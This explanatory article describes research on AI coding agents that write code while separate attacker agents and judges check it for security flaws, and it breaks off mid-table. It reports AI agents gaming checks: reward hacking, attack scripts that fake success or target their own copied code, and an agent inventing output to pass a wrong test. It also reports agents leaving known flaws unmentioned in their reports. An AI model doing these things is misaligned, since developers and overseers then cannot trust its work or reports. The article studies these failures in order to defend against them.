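# Secure code generation with separate coding and attacking agents

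## Why functional tests miss insecure code, and what an attacker adds

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a software project, editing its files and running programs in it. A developer describes a feature in ordinary language and the agent writes the code. It is fairly easy to check whether the feature works, since the project's tests pass or fail. It is much harder to check whether the feature is safe from deliberate misuse, and coding agents often deliver features that work but are not safe. In 2026 several research groups tried to deal with this by having one agent write the code, another attack it, and a separate component decide whether the attack succeeded.

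### An invoice endpoint

Suppose a company's web application needs an endpoint (an address at which the server carries out one operation) that lets a customer download an invoice as a PDF. A coding agent might write this:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def download_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        abort(404)
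    return send_file(invoice.pdf_path)
```

The function looks up the invoice by the number in the address and sends the file. The obvious tests all pass. Alice logs in, requests her own invoice, number 1041, and receives the right PDF. She requests a number that does not exist and gets a "not found" error. The server rejects a visitor who has not logged in.

Then Alice changes one digit and requests invoice 1042, which belongs to Bob, and the server sends her Bob's invoice. The code checks that somebody has logged in but never compares that person with the invoice's owner. Her single request breaks a rule that the feature request probably never mentioned, namely that nobody receives another user's invoice. The repair takes two lines before the final one:

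```python
    if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id:
        abort(404)
```

This mistake is *CWE-639* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's worked example is also an invoice lookup. The developer in that example blocked a different attack, in which someone smuggles database commands into an input field. The web page lists only the user's own invoices, so nobody clicking through it would notice a problem, but an attacker can skip the page and request someone else's invoice directly. MITRE recommends checking the user's permission every time they access data. Broken access control, the wider family of such flaws, ranks first in the list of web application risks by the security non-profit OWASP (2025).

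### What a test shows and what an invariant demands

A functional test fixes an input and the output that should follow. If P is the program, n passing tests establish

P(x₁) = y₁, P(x₂) = y₂, …, P(xₙ) = yₙ

and say nothing about any other input. A security invariant is a statement that must hold in every execution. Write E(P) for the set of all executions that P can produce, with any user, any request and any state of the database, and I(e) for "in execution e, invoices go only to their owners". The invariant is

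∀ e ∈ E(P): I(e)

and its negation is

∃ e* ∈ E(P): ¬I(e*)

Alice's request for invoice 1042 is such an e*, and one is enough to refute the invariant. If k attacks fail, that establishes only I(e₁), …, I(eₖ) and leaves the rest of E(P) open. To prove the invariant, an attacker would have to try every possible execution, which is infeasible even in this example. Ten thousand customers and a hundred thousand invoices make a billion pairs, not counting negative numbers, expired sessions or simultaneous requests. Dijkstra (1972) made the same point about software in general in *The Humble Programmer*, where he wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but cannot show that it has none. How strong a failed attack is as evidence depends on how often the attacker finds flaws that exist.

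Functional requirements such as "Every customer can download their own invoices" are also universal statements, which a handful of tests does not prove. The difference is who picks the untested inputs. Customers mostly send ordinary requests, so tests that resemble those requests are a reasonable sample, and a fault that appears once in a million requests does limited harm. An attacker looks for the request that triggers the fault and can then send it repeatedly. Tests drawn from normal use can therefore be poor evidence of security even when they are good evidence of function.

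A static analyzer examines source code without running it, typically by following data from "sources", such as a web address, to "sinks", such as a database query, and flagging dangerous patterns on the way. In principle, this covers executions that no tester thought of. But the invoice number travels from the address to the database in the secure version of the endpoint too, so the analyzer needs a rule requiring an ownership check on that path. MITRE nonetheless rates the effectiveness of static analysis against this weakness as high, though it claims only that the method finds some instances.

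### How often working code is insecure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the best-known measurement of the gap. "Vibe coding" means letting an agent write software with little human review. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 feature requests from 100 open-source Python projects and covers 79 CWE types.

In each task, a coding agent rebuilds a feature that a human programmer once built insecurely. The researchers started with more than 20,000 recorded code changes that fixed known vulnerabilities. They kept the Python ones that also changed the project's tests, and went back to the version just before each fix. One agent then deleted the affected feature, and another, told not to mention security, wrote a request to rebuild it.

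Separate functional and security test suites score the result, averaging about 67 functional and 3.5 security tests per task. To validate them, the researchers ran both suites on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail. The old vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, as in the invoice example, and the fixed version had to pass everything. A security test taken from one developer's fix might reject a different but equally safe solution, so five software engineers reviewed the tests and rewrote those that depended on the original fix. The coding agent does not see any of these tests. A held-out test is one that no agent in the process sees and that is used only to score the outcome.

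SWE-agent, an open framework that lets a model work in a code repository, produced the most working solutions when running Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from May 2025. Its solutions were functionally correct for 57.0% of the tasks (about 106) and both correct and secure for 11.8% (about 22), so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Across all twelve combinations of three frameworks and four models, the share of tasks with correct and secure solutions ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. Results were worst on tasks that required changes to more than two files, where SWE-agent with Claude solved 3.0% correctly and securely, compared with 15.4% of single-file tasks.

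More capable models did not reliably write safer code. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro wrote twice as many working solutions as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But among the tasks that all four models solved, on average 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That comparison covers a few dozen tasks at most. Scores have risen since. The best entry in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (April 2026) reached 84.9% functional and 24.0% secure on an older 200-task version of SusVibes. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured secure shares of 12% to 21% without an attacker and 17% to 25% with one.

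Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which a human had already made a security mistake, and much ordinary code offers no opportunity for one, so 79.3% should not be read as the share of all agent-written code that is insecure. However, the security tests for a task mostly target one known weakness, so a solution that passes them may still have others.

Some of the failures resemble the invoice example. One task asks for the session object of aiohttp-session, a library that web applications use to remember who has logged in. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that reads a session's start time and maximum age but never checks whether the session has expired. Sessions work in normal use, but the code also accepts a cookie that somebody copied months ago.

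A task from the web framework Django produced a flaw that shows up only when two executions are compared. The agent had to write the function that checks a password against its stored, scrambled form, a computation that is slow by design. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check of about the same length. Claude's version returned immediately for such accounts, so an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist. The invariant therefore has to cover pairs of executions, and a demonstration of the flaw needs both runs.

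The prompt that produced the 57.0% functional and 11.8% correct-and-secure shares already included a reminder to follow security best practices. Zhao and colleagues then gave the same agent more specific hints. When it first had to choose the relevant weaknesses from a list of CWE types, the correct-and-secure share rose to 14.5%, but the functional share fell to 50.0%. When the prompt named the weakness type that the task targeted, the correct-and-secure share was 15.1% and the functional share was 55.4%. The larger of the two security gains amounts to about six tasks out of 186, with one attempt at each, so it is weak evidence that such hints help.

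One problem with the first hint was that the agent often chose the wrong weaknesses. It selected about seven types per task, though most tasks have one, and even when its solutions were secure, it had identified only two thirds of the true types. The other hint avoids this problem, but most working solutions were still insecure. An agent can know that access control matters without noticing that Alice can request invoice 1042.

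### Why the author of code is a poor attacker of it

A study from ETH Zurich gives reasons to doubt that a coding agent will attack its own code before handing it in unless asked to. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents copy flaws from the code around them. The researchers gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of similar existing code. For the invoice endpoint, this would mean placing a finished receipt-download endpoint beside it, once with the ownership check and once without.

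The more realistic half of the study used 20 places in five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg, each of which once had a memory-safety vulnerability. Such a flaw typically lets a program read or write outside the memory reserved for it. The researchers removed the code at each place, asked an agent to fill it in, and ran the exploit known to trigger the old flaw. An exploit, or proof of concept, is a runnable script or input that makes a program violate an invariant. An implementation succeeded if the project compiled and the exploit failed.

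With insecure code elsewhere in the project, the success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower on average than with secure code. It fell for all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and fell most for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 91.0% to 42.0%. The gap was 7.8 points in the other half of the study, where agents wrote 96 web backends next to unrelated finished applications they didn't need to read.

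Warnings helped only partly. In the C and C++ projects, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained when agents received either an instruction not to bring in bugs from existing code or a general reminder about security. On the web backends, the instruction about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, compared with an instruction to follow the project's style. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure.

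Sun and colleagues then went back to the agents that had written C and C++ implementations containing the target flaw. When asked to review the code for bugs, the agents named the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of the explanations the agent cited another place in the project with a similar vulnerability. Without prompting, the agents mentioned the flaw in only 0% to 11.8% of the final messages accompanying vulnerable code, depending on the model.

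Ignorance, then, explains only a minority of these failures. The agents could usually see the problem when asked, but while writing they followed the project's conventions. This is a good argument for a separate attacking step but a weaker one for a separate attacking model, because the same model found most of the flaws in the same conversation. The 69.9% is a true-positive rate, the share of vulnerable items that a checker flags. The researchers did not measure the false-positive rate, the share of sound items wrongly flagged, which matters because an agent that flags everything is of little use to a developer. The agents also failed to name about three flaws in ten, even though the question itself hinted at a bug.

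Tests that the code's author writes have a related weakness. Le and colleagues note that when a model supplies the expected results for its own tests, those results can reflect what the program does rather than what it should do. An agent that assumes any logged-in customer may fetch any invoice could write a test in which Alice requests invoice 1042 and expects a PDF. The test passes, and correcting the mistake would make it fail.

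### Dividing the work

In systems that separate coding from attacking, the attacker is a model that searches for an input, script or code change that breaks a security invariant. For the invoice endpoint, it might write a script that creates two customers, logs in as one and requests the other's invoice. Running the script produces an execution trace, a record of the run's inputs, outputs, errors, side effects and calls. The trace would show that Alice logged in, requested invoice 1042 and received a PDF belonging to Bob.

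The judge decides whether this is a violation. It can be a fixed rule, such as a comparison between the invoice's owner and the logged-in customer. It can also be a check for whether the program crashes, another model, or a mixture of these. A counterexample is an exploit together with the trace that shows the violation. The attacker and the judge make up the verifier.

Keeping the judge separate from the attacker is useful because an attacker that rules on its own attacks may report successes that never happened. Le and colleagues add that judging a trace is easier than judging source code. The judge only has to decide whether a single execution broke the rule, instead of considering all of the many executions the code allows.

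Many systems use a reviewer instead of an attacker, or alongside one. A reviewer is a model that judges code by reading it, without running it, as the agents in the ETH Zurich study did when reviewing their own work. It can notice flaws that no script has reached, and it needs no working test environment. But it gives only an opinion, whereas anyone can rerun an attacker's counterexample. A counterexample also gives the coding agent more precise feedback. A script that fetches Bob's invoice from Alice's account shows the agent which request to block, which a comment like "Possible access-control problem" does not.

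Developers can use the attacker's verdicts to repair code at run time. The coding agent submits a solution, the attacker tries to break it, and the coding agent uses any counterexample to revise the code and resubmit it, usually up to a fixed number of rounds. The underlying model doesn't change, so these repairs don't carry over to the next task. Developers can also use the verdicts in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make outputs with a high score, or reward, more likely. The model writes many solutions, loses reward for those the attacker breaks, and gradually changes how it writes code. This takes far more computation at the outset, but the trained model may then need no attacker when it is in use.

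The coding agent works towards a verdict that is only a proxy signal for security, and a model can sometimes improve a proxy without improving what it stands for. Earning the score without doing the task is known as reward hacking. For example, an invoice endpoint that refuses every request satisfies the invariant that no user receives another user's invoice, because it returns no invoices at all. Researchers therefore usually count a solution only if it passes both functional and security tests. One common measure, Func-Sec@1, is the share of tasks whose first submitted solution passes both.

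A subtler way to avoid fixing the flaw is to block only the request in the counterexample, which protects invoice 1042 but leaves invoice 1043 exposed. An attacker that repeats its old script will report that the code is now secure. A held-out test catches the problem if it requests a different invoice.

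## MACGen: cooperating agents without an attacker

MACGen, a system from August 2026, divides the work of writing secure code among a planner, a security advisor, a code generator and a reviewer. They all work on the same program, and none of them tries to break it. In *MACGEN*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the system with one language model at a time playing all four roles under different instructions. MACGen checks the code's syntax but never runs it, so the agents judge its security only by reading it. This makes MACGen a useful baseline for systems that include an attacker.

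### From plan to approval

In the invoice endpoint example, the planner turns the feature request into a short list of steps: confirm that someone has logged in, look up the invoice, and send the PDF. The code generator writes a draft from this plan, and that draft could easily be the version that sends Bob's invoice to Alice.

The security advisor reads the draft and decides whether it needs a security analysis. Its instructions list eight kinds of risky contact with the outside world, including untrusted input, database queries, file access and login handling. If the draft involves none of them, or seems to handle them safely, the advisor exits early. The invoice endpoint takes a number from a web address and uses it to query a database, so the advisor should continue to the analysis.

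It then uses the request and the plan to identify which CWE types are likely to arise in the task, and searches a library of security standards for each group of these types. The library holds guidance from OWASP and the CERT coding standards for C and C++, among others, which GPT-5.1 had rewritten into a uniform format. In a manual check of 100 rewritten entries, the researchers found three with badly distorted meaning and three with incorrect advice. The advisor uses the search results to write one to three guidelines for the task, such as "compare the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer before sending the file". It also rereads the draft for small visible faults, such as a password written into the code, and adds at most two one-line suggestions. Finally, it drops or rewrites any advice that would break the requested feature.

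The code generator now writes a new version from the plan and the guidelines, and the reviewer reads it in two passes. In the first, it sees the request and the code but not the guidelines, and judges only whether the feature works. In the second, it also sees the guidelines and looks for security problems. To limit false alarms, its instructions let it report a problem only if it can give a concrete input that triggers it. For the invoice endpoint, that input would be Alice's request for invoice 1042, which is very close to what an attacker would produce, except that nobody runs it.

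If either pass finds a fault, the reviewer proposes a fix of at most three lines and the code generator revises the program. The loop ends when the reviewer approves the code in both passes or after two rounds, so a user may receive code that the reviewer never approved.

### Earlier systems

One forerunner, *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024), did run the code. It first paired a coding agent with a model that read the code for CWE weaknesses, for up to four rounds. It then used fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. A third agent proposed the first inputs, and the system mutated them for 150 iterations and sent any input that crashed the program to the coding agent.

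The number of vulnerable programs fell from 59 to 44 out of 121, but fuzzing seems to have contributed little. It covered 65 programs and found crashes in five, all of which the coding agent fixed. Looking for crashes also misses flaws that don't stop the program, such as a server sending Alice the wrong invoice. The counts of 59 and 44 come from Bandit, a static analyzer. For several other methods, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reported that static analyzers rated 65% to 98% of the output secure when only 3% to 13% was both secure and working.

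*INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relied more on discussion. Two critics, one concerned with safety and the other with helpfulness, discuss the code in a shared conversation and can use web search and a code interpreter. They comment once before the program runs, because unchecked code can do damage such as deleting data, and again afterwards. *SCGAgent* (2025) combined guidelines for particular CWE types with unit tests written by a model.

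Yu and colleagues argue that critics that share a conversation start doing each other's jobs. In their example, code for extracting a file tried to resolve a destination path that did not exist yet and got nothing back. The helpfulness critic should have caught this ordinary bug, but it had just read the safety critic's remarks and commented on security instead. MACGen's agents therefore pass on only finished outputs, such as the plan or the guidelines, and never the reasoning behind them.

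### What the cooperation achieved

MACGen runs no attacks, but the benchmarks used to evaluate it do. *CWEval* (2025) has 119 short programming tasks in five languages, each with functional tests and with security tests that run the program on inputs meant to trigger one particular weakness. *BaxBench* (2025) is harder. Its 392 tasks each require a complete web backend, which the benchmark attacks with exploits written by experts. Both benchmarks yield a Func-Sec@1 score.

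The researchers used six models on CWEval, from the small open Qwen3-8B to GPT-4o, and four on BaxBench, of which Claude Sonnet 5 was the strongest. They compared MACGen with direct prompting, INDICT and three systems that retrieve security advice for a single model. *RESCUE* (2025) was the best of those three on CWEval.

| Method | CWEval, GPT-4o: functional | CWEval, GPT-4o: Func-Sec@1 | BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 5: functional | BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 5: Func-Sec@1 | Cost of 25 CWEval tasks, GPT-4o |
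|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 80.7% | 50.4% | 58.2% | 42.3% | not reported |
| RESCUE | 78.2% | 67.2% | 65.1% | 51.3% | $0.23 |
| INDICT | 62.2% | 56.3% | 79.3% | 59.7% | $4.68 |
| MACGen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 79.3% | 61.2% | $0.91 |

On CWEval, GPT-4o alone wrote 96 working programs, 36 of them insecure. With MACGen it wrote 95, of which 11 were insecure. Averaged over the six models, Func-Sec@1 rose by 19.6 percentage points and functionality fell by only 0.6. INDICT reduced functionality by 9.2 points on average. This fits an earlier result from RESCUE's own evaluation, where INDICT had the lowest functional score of all the methods compared.

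MACGen's lead over RESCUE is less certain. With GPT-4o, the lead is four tasks, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with more randomness in the model's output, RESCUE scored higher on first attempts, 69.2% to 67.0%. RESCUE also costs about a quarter as much as MACGen. Still, MACGen beat RESCUE with all six models in the main comparison, including by 15 points with GPT-4o-mini, so its advantage is probably real, though the size is uncertain.

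On BaxBench, most of the improvement with Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, came from getting more applications to work at all. The number of working backends rose from 228 to 311, and the number of those that were insecure rose from 62 to 71. The insecure share of working backends fell from 27% to 23%. With GPT-4o, it fell from 54% to 37%.

Newer models also leave less room for improvement on CWEval. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) reports a Func-Sec@1 of 81.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with no help, well above MACGen's best score with older models. Adding a reviewer with no security guidelines raised it to 87.9%.

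### Which roles mattered

Yu and colleagues ran an ablation of the agent roles using GPT-4o on CWEval. Direct prompting scored 50.4% on Func-Sec@1. Adding only the planner raised this to 54.6%, only the reviewer to 62.2%, and only the security advisor to 66.4%. However, the advisor lowered functionality from 80.7% to 73.9%. Combining it with the planner recovered most of that loss and raised Func-Sec@1 to 68.1%.

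Once the code generator had a plan and good advice, the reviewer added only 2.5 points, or three tasks, which could be chance. The most important part of the advisor's work was reading the draft. The score fell to 56.3% without this step, compared with 62.2% without the retrieved standards.

A further experiment tested the paper's claim about shared conversations by giving the agents each other's full reasoning. On CWEval, GPT-4o-mini fell from 66.4% to 46.2%, while GPT-4o lost only two tasks. On BaxBench, GPT-4o lost more, dropping 8.7 points against 2.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Keeping the agents' reasoning separate helped in all four comparisons, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict.

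### The case for cooperation

Cooperating agents are fairly cheap to run. On the 25 Python tasks in the table, MACGen cost about four cents and took 28 seconds per task. It used 16% as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as INDICT. Yu and colleagues did not compare MACGen with a system that has an attacker, but such a system also needs a test environment. For the invoice endpoint, that environment would include a database with at least two customers.

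A system can also advise the coding agent before it writes the final code, which reduces the need for repairs. Al Mamun and Uddin's own system, SecGent, first gives the coding agent relevant CWE entries, then uses model-written tests to guide repairs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it reached 89.4% before any repair and 92.1% afterwards, so about three quarters of the gain over the unaided model came before the test-guided repairs.

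An advisor also doesn't need a working exploit, so it can recommend a stronger encryption method without first breaking the weak one. It also avoids the risk that an automated test is wrong. In one SecGent task, the program had to list a directory's contents, and a model-written test wrongly expected the list to include the directory's own name. The coding agent made the test pass by inventing an entry, which broke a correct program. Such damage was rare, though. Of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept, 11 damaged a program that had been functional and secure, while 71 produced a functional and secure program.

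### What reading can miss

The weakness of this design is that the agents approve code by reading it, using guidelines that may omit the relevant threat. In log injection (CWE-117), for example, a program copies a user's text into its log unchanged, so the user can include a line break and forge a second log entry. Yu and colleagues traced some of MACGen's remaining failures to the advisor, which had classified such tasks as simple and exited early. With GPT-4o, the advisor exited early on 30 of the 119 tasks, and two of the resulting programs worked but were insecure. With GPT-4o-mini, it exited early on 13 tasks, and three of the programs worked but were insecure.

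More roles may not help if the same model plays all of them and has the same blind spot each time. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on CWEval. In every model family and every release, nearly all working solutions to the log tasks were open to injection. However, the prompts did not mention security, and Sun and colleagues' agents often recognised flaws in their own code when asked, so a reviewer might do better than these results suggest.

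Retrieval doesn't reliably fill the gap, because a feature request describes what the code should do and seldom includes what could go wrong. When Al Mamun and Uddin searched the CWE list with the task description alone, the weakness the benchmark tests for was among the top five results in 47.1% of tasks. Their best method, which first has a model generate a hypothetical insecure solution and then searches based on that, reached 89.1%. It missed the tested weakness in the other 13 of 119 tasks, although in four of those it found another weakness relevant to the tests.

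A reviewer without specific guidance seems to miss even more. On four open models, the plain reviewer raised the share of programs passing the security tests from 54% to 62% on average. Giving a single model the retrieved CWE entries, with no reviewer, raised it to 70%.

A correct guideline can still lead to a wrong approval. Some CWEval tasks require a program to check the digital signature on a token. MACGen's agents correctly called for a signature check, but they accepted a family of signing algorithms where the secure solution allows only one. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer should test whether a defence is sufficient as well as whether it is present. No agent in MACGen forges a token, which would have shown whether the check was sufficient.

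Text surrounding the code can also bias a reviewer's verdict even when the code stays the same. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in all eight models it tested. In the 2026 counterexample study by Le and colleagues, models judged security more accurately from execution traces than from source code.

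## FALCON: attack scripts judged by what the program did

FALCON, which Le and colleagues presented in October 2026, judges code by what it does under attack. One model writes attack scripts, a sandbox runs them against the coding agent's program, and a judge examines the execution traces. The attacker may not state what the correct outcome would be, and the judge never sees the source code. (The paper calls the judge alone the "verifier".)

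This split simplifies both jobs because the attacker does not need to know how the program should respond to its attack, and the judge only has to assess a finished run.

### One script, from attack to verdict

When the coding agent submits a change, FALCON lists the functions, methods and classes that the change touched, leaving out test files. The attacker writes five to ten scripts for each one. It sees the feature request, the change and the target function, but it may not look at the project's tests, which could reveal what the benchmark checks. It is told to try different kinds of attack instead of variations on one, and to include attacks that follow a login session or a cache from one state to the next.

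For the insecure invoice endpoint, a script might look like this:

```python
import json
from shop import app, db

db.add_user("alice", password="a")
bob = db.add_user("bob", password="b")
with open("/tmp/1042.pdf", "w") as f:
    f.write("FALCON_CANARY_bob")
db.add_invoice(id=1042, owner_id=bob.id, pdf_path="/tmp/1042.pdf")

client = app.test_client()
client.post("/login", data={"name": "alice", "password": "a"})
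reply = client.get("/invoices/1042")

print("FALCON_OBSERVATION:" + json.dumps({
    "user": "alice",
    "status": reply.status_code,
    "body": reply.get_data(as_text=True),
}))
```

The string in Bob's file is a canary, a marker that is easy to recognise if it appears where it shouldn't. The script prints what came back without comparing it to anything.

FALCON then checks that the attack is genuine. It applies nine rules before the script runs. These would reject this script if it defined its own `download_invoice`, or if it opened Bob's file itself and printed the canary. FALCON applies three more rules to the trace, which must show that the real `download_invoice` ran and produced the evidence. If Alice's login had failed, the server would have rejected her request before calling that function, and FALCON would have discarded the run as inconclusive.

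The judge first checks for crashes, such as memory errors, and finds none here. It then runs 21 detectors, fixed rules that each check for the visible sign of one kind of exploit. The detector for log injection, for example, fires when the attacker's text adds a line to the program's log. The detector for authorisation bypass fires when the program gives a canary-marked resource to a user the task excludes. If the feature request specified that customers may download only their own invoices, Alice's request should trigger this detector.

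Feature requests often leave such things out. FALCON still relies on a model's judgement when no detector fires and the trace isn't obviously harmless. The model reads the trace together with the request and must answer "secure" or "insecure". Its instructions count access to a resource outside the intended scope as a violation, so it would probably label this run "insecure", but it would have to infer that invoices are private.

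The coding agent receives the script, the trace and the reason for the verdict, then revises the code and resubmits it. This repeats for up to five rounds.

### "Secure" and "no evidence"

Write T(P) for the set of traces from genuine attacks on a program P. FALCON's overall verdict on P is:

- *insecure*, if ∃ τ ∈ T(P) such that the judge finds a violation in τ
- *secure*, if T(P) ≠ ∅ and the judge finds no violation in any τ ∈ T(P)
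- *no evidence*, if T(P) = ∅

"No evidence" is a separate verdict from "secure" because a program that no script reached hasn't been tested. If every script against the invoice endpoint failed to log in, the test setup would be broken and the results wouldn't show whether the program was secure.

The distinction seems to matter less in practice than it could, because the repair loop ends when FALCON finds no violation, so a program with no evidence against it apparently passes too. To save model calls, a set of clearing rules marks uneventful traces as safe, so a "secure" verdict can also rest on very little evidence. Le and colleagues acknowledge that "secure" means only that no accepted script exposed a violation within the budget.

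### Faked attacks

The check for genuine attacks addresses a problem that Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured in *PoC-Gym*. They asked coding agents to write exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each exploit had to confirm that it had worked and then print a success marker. Of 338 runs, 116 appeared to succeed, but only 65 of those reached the vulnerable code.

Some of the other 51 exploits targeted the wrong flaw because the agent had received a vague description or a misleading path through the code. Others were fakes. One agent was supposed to attack an archive library that could be made to write files outside the chosen folder, but it wrote its own unpacking function with the same flaw and attacked that instead. Another script printed a success message even when its own check had failed.

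In some runs, Gezgin and colleagues also required the exploit to reach a code location that a static analyzer had linked to the flaw. In those runs, 33% of apparent successes missed the vulnerable code, compared with 58% in runs without the requirement. The prompts also differed, so the requirement may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results are good evidence that an attacker's own report of success is unreliable, at least for the 2025 models in this study.

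FALCON's attacker has less opportunity to cheat because it isn't asked whether its attack worked. On the SusVibes benchmark, the check rejected 11.39% of 24,515 scripts, about a fifth of those before they ran. Many of the rejected scripts may have been failed attacks rather than fakes, because the check also rejects scripts that never reach their target. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many fakes the check missed. For Python, the check analyses the script's structure, but for other languages it matches surface patterns and can miss a substitution written in an unusual way.

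### Four signals over five rounds

If a security signal reports that code is getting safer, is it? Le and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4-mini solve the 119 CWEval tasks and revise its solutions over five rounds, with feedback from one of four sources:

- FALCON, with GPT-5.4-mini also acting as attacker and as the model that reads traces.
- CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer.
- A reviewer, which judged the source code against a list of security criteria.
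- An attacker without a separate judge, which wrote complete security tests including the expected outputs.

CWEval's own functional and security tests, which none of the four could see, then scored the results.

| Signal | Gain on its own verdict (points) | Func-Sec@1, round one | Func-Sec@1, round five | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 61.34% | 86.55% | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 61.34% | 68.07% | 6.7 |
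| Reviewer | 16.0 | 60.50% | 60.50% | 0.0 |
| Attacker that sets expected outputs | 11.8 | 61.34% | 59.66% | −1.7 |

Only FALCON and CodeQL produced actual progress, although all four signals indicated it. FALCON's gain was 30 tasks, 24 of them from the first revision.

The reviewer probably failed because models are poor at judging this code by reading it. In a separate test, three other models read source code and flagged 70% to 73% of the insecure cases, but also 37% to 51% of the secure ones. A reviewer like that keeps asking the coding agent to repair secure code. It also approves more than a quarter of the insecure programs at each reading, and a repair loop gives it several readings. If its verdicts were independent, a program that stayed insecure would have about an 80% chance of being approved within five attempts. Real verdicts on similar code are surely less independent, but approvals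 can still rise while the code remains just as insecure.

The reviewer's flat score also hides some movement. Its feedback gained six tasks in Python and lost four in C++ and two in Go.

The attacker that set expected outputs had to predict what a secure program would return. When it predicted wrongly, the coding agent could pass only by breaking correct code. The number of tasks solved rose from 73 to 77 by round three and then fell to 71. The loop may have repaired some real flaws early on and then started changing code to pass mistaken tests, although a difference of six tasks could also be chance.

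Security tests can work as feedback. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), failures on visible tests prompted revisions in 113 of 135 CWEval trials. The revisions repaired 44 programs and broke the functionality of eight. This makes it more likely that the problem in FALCON's comparison came from the expected outputs than from the use of tests.

CodeQL did help, but only modestly, because it misses so much insecure code. In the separate accuracy test, it flagged only 34% of insecure cases. *CWEval* illustrates the problem with a CodeQL rule about checking web addresses, which catches two inadequate checks, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one. Even a correct warning may not lead to a repair. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) describes a model that received a CodeQL warning about file paths and made changes that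 looked like security fixes but still let a path escape its directory.

Each signal apparently had only one run, so the difference between the reviewer and the output-setting attacker means little. FALCON's lead of 22 tasks over CodeQL is much too large to be chance. But FALCON uses far more computation per round than a single reading does, and the experiment did not test a reviewer with the same amount of computation.

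FALCON improved several models. On CWEval, it raised GPT-5.4-nano from 52.9% to 77.3% and GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.4%. On SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark of 98 tasks derived mostly from real vulnerabilities, it raised GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions by 22.5 to 24.0 points. Newer models have less to gain, since Santos de Moura and colleagues found that only 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts at CWEval worked but were insecure.

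### How accurate the judge is

To test the judge separately from the attacker, Le and colleagues ran CWEval's own test inputs, for which the correct verdict is known, on code from three GPT models. These are averages over nine runs:

| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash check | 68.3% | 2.2% | 83.05% | $0 |
| Crash check and detectors | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.54% | $0 |
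| Full judge with GPT-5-mini | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.68% | $0.030 |
| Full judge with GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.58% | $0.085 |
| GPT-5.2 reading every trace | 99.8% | 23.9% | 87.99% | $0.634 |
| GPT-5.2 reading source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.16% | $1.227 |
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.68% | $0 |

The paper gives the costs in dollars per example, which can't be right. GPT-5.2 used about 1,600 tokens for each reading of source code, so $1.227 per reading would mean a price of almost $800 per million tokens. The amounts are more likely totals for one pass through the benchmark, which would put each reading at about one cent. The ratios hold either way, so the full judge with GPT-5.2 still costs about a fourteenth as much as having the same model read the source.

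All three models that Le and colleagues tested were 16 to 27 points more accurate on traces than on source code, but for different reasons. GPT-5.2 missed 28% of violations in source code and almost none in traces. DeepSeek V4 Flash found slightly fewer violations in traces, but its false-positive rate fell from 37% to 4%. The comparison somewhat favours traces, because each trace came from an input that someone had already chosen to test the flaw, while a model reading source code has to think of that input itself.

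The fixed rules account for most of the full judge's advantage. When GPT-5.2 judged every trace itself, it wrongly flagged 23.9% of the secure ones. The full judge wrongly flagged only 2.7%, because the clearing rules settle most harmless traces before they reach the model. Some of these rules are narrow. A database query passes only if it returned nothing, and one sign of safe encryption is that the modern AES method works while the obsolete DES method fails. Such rules suit small, self-contained tasks like CWEval's but might clear far fewer traces in a large application.

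Le and colleagues wrote the detectors from the CWE list's descriptions and did not tune them on benchmark results, which reduces the risk that they fit CWEval too closely. But the detectors cover only 33 CWE types, and the paper lists the dependence on handmade rules among FALCON's limits. The crash check alone caught 68% of violations, which is odd because many of CWEval's flaws, such as log injection, don't normally crash a program. The test inputs may over-represent flaws that do, in which case the judge could be less accurate on other flaws.

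### How much the attacker finds

The judge's accuracy matters only if a script reaches the flaw, which is the harder part. To measure how well models do this, Le and colleagues had four models attack CWEval solutions written by GPT-5.4 and counted the programs in which the full judge found at least one violation.

| Scripts requested per task | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
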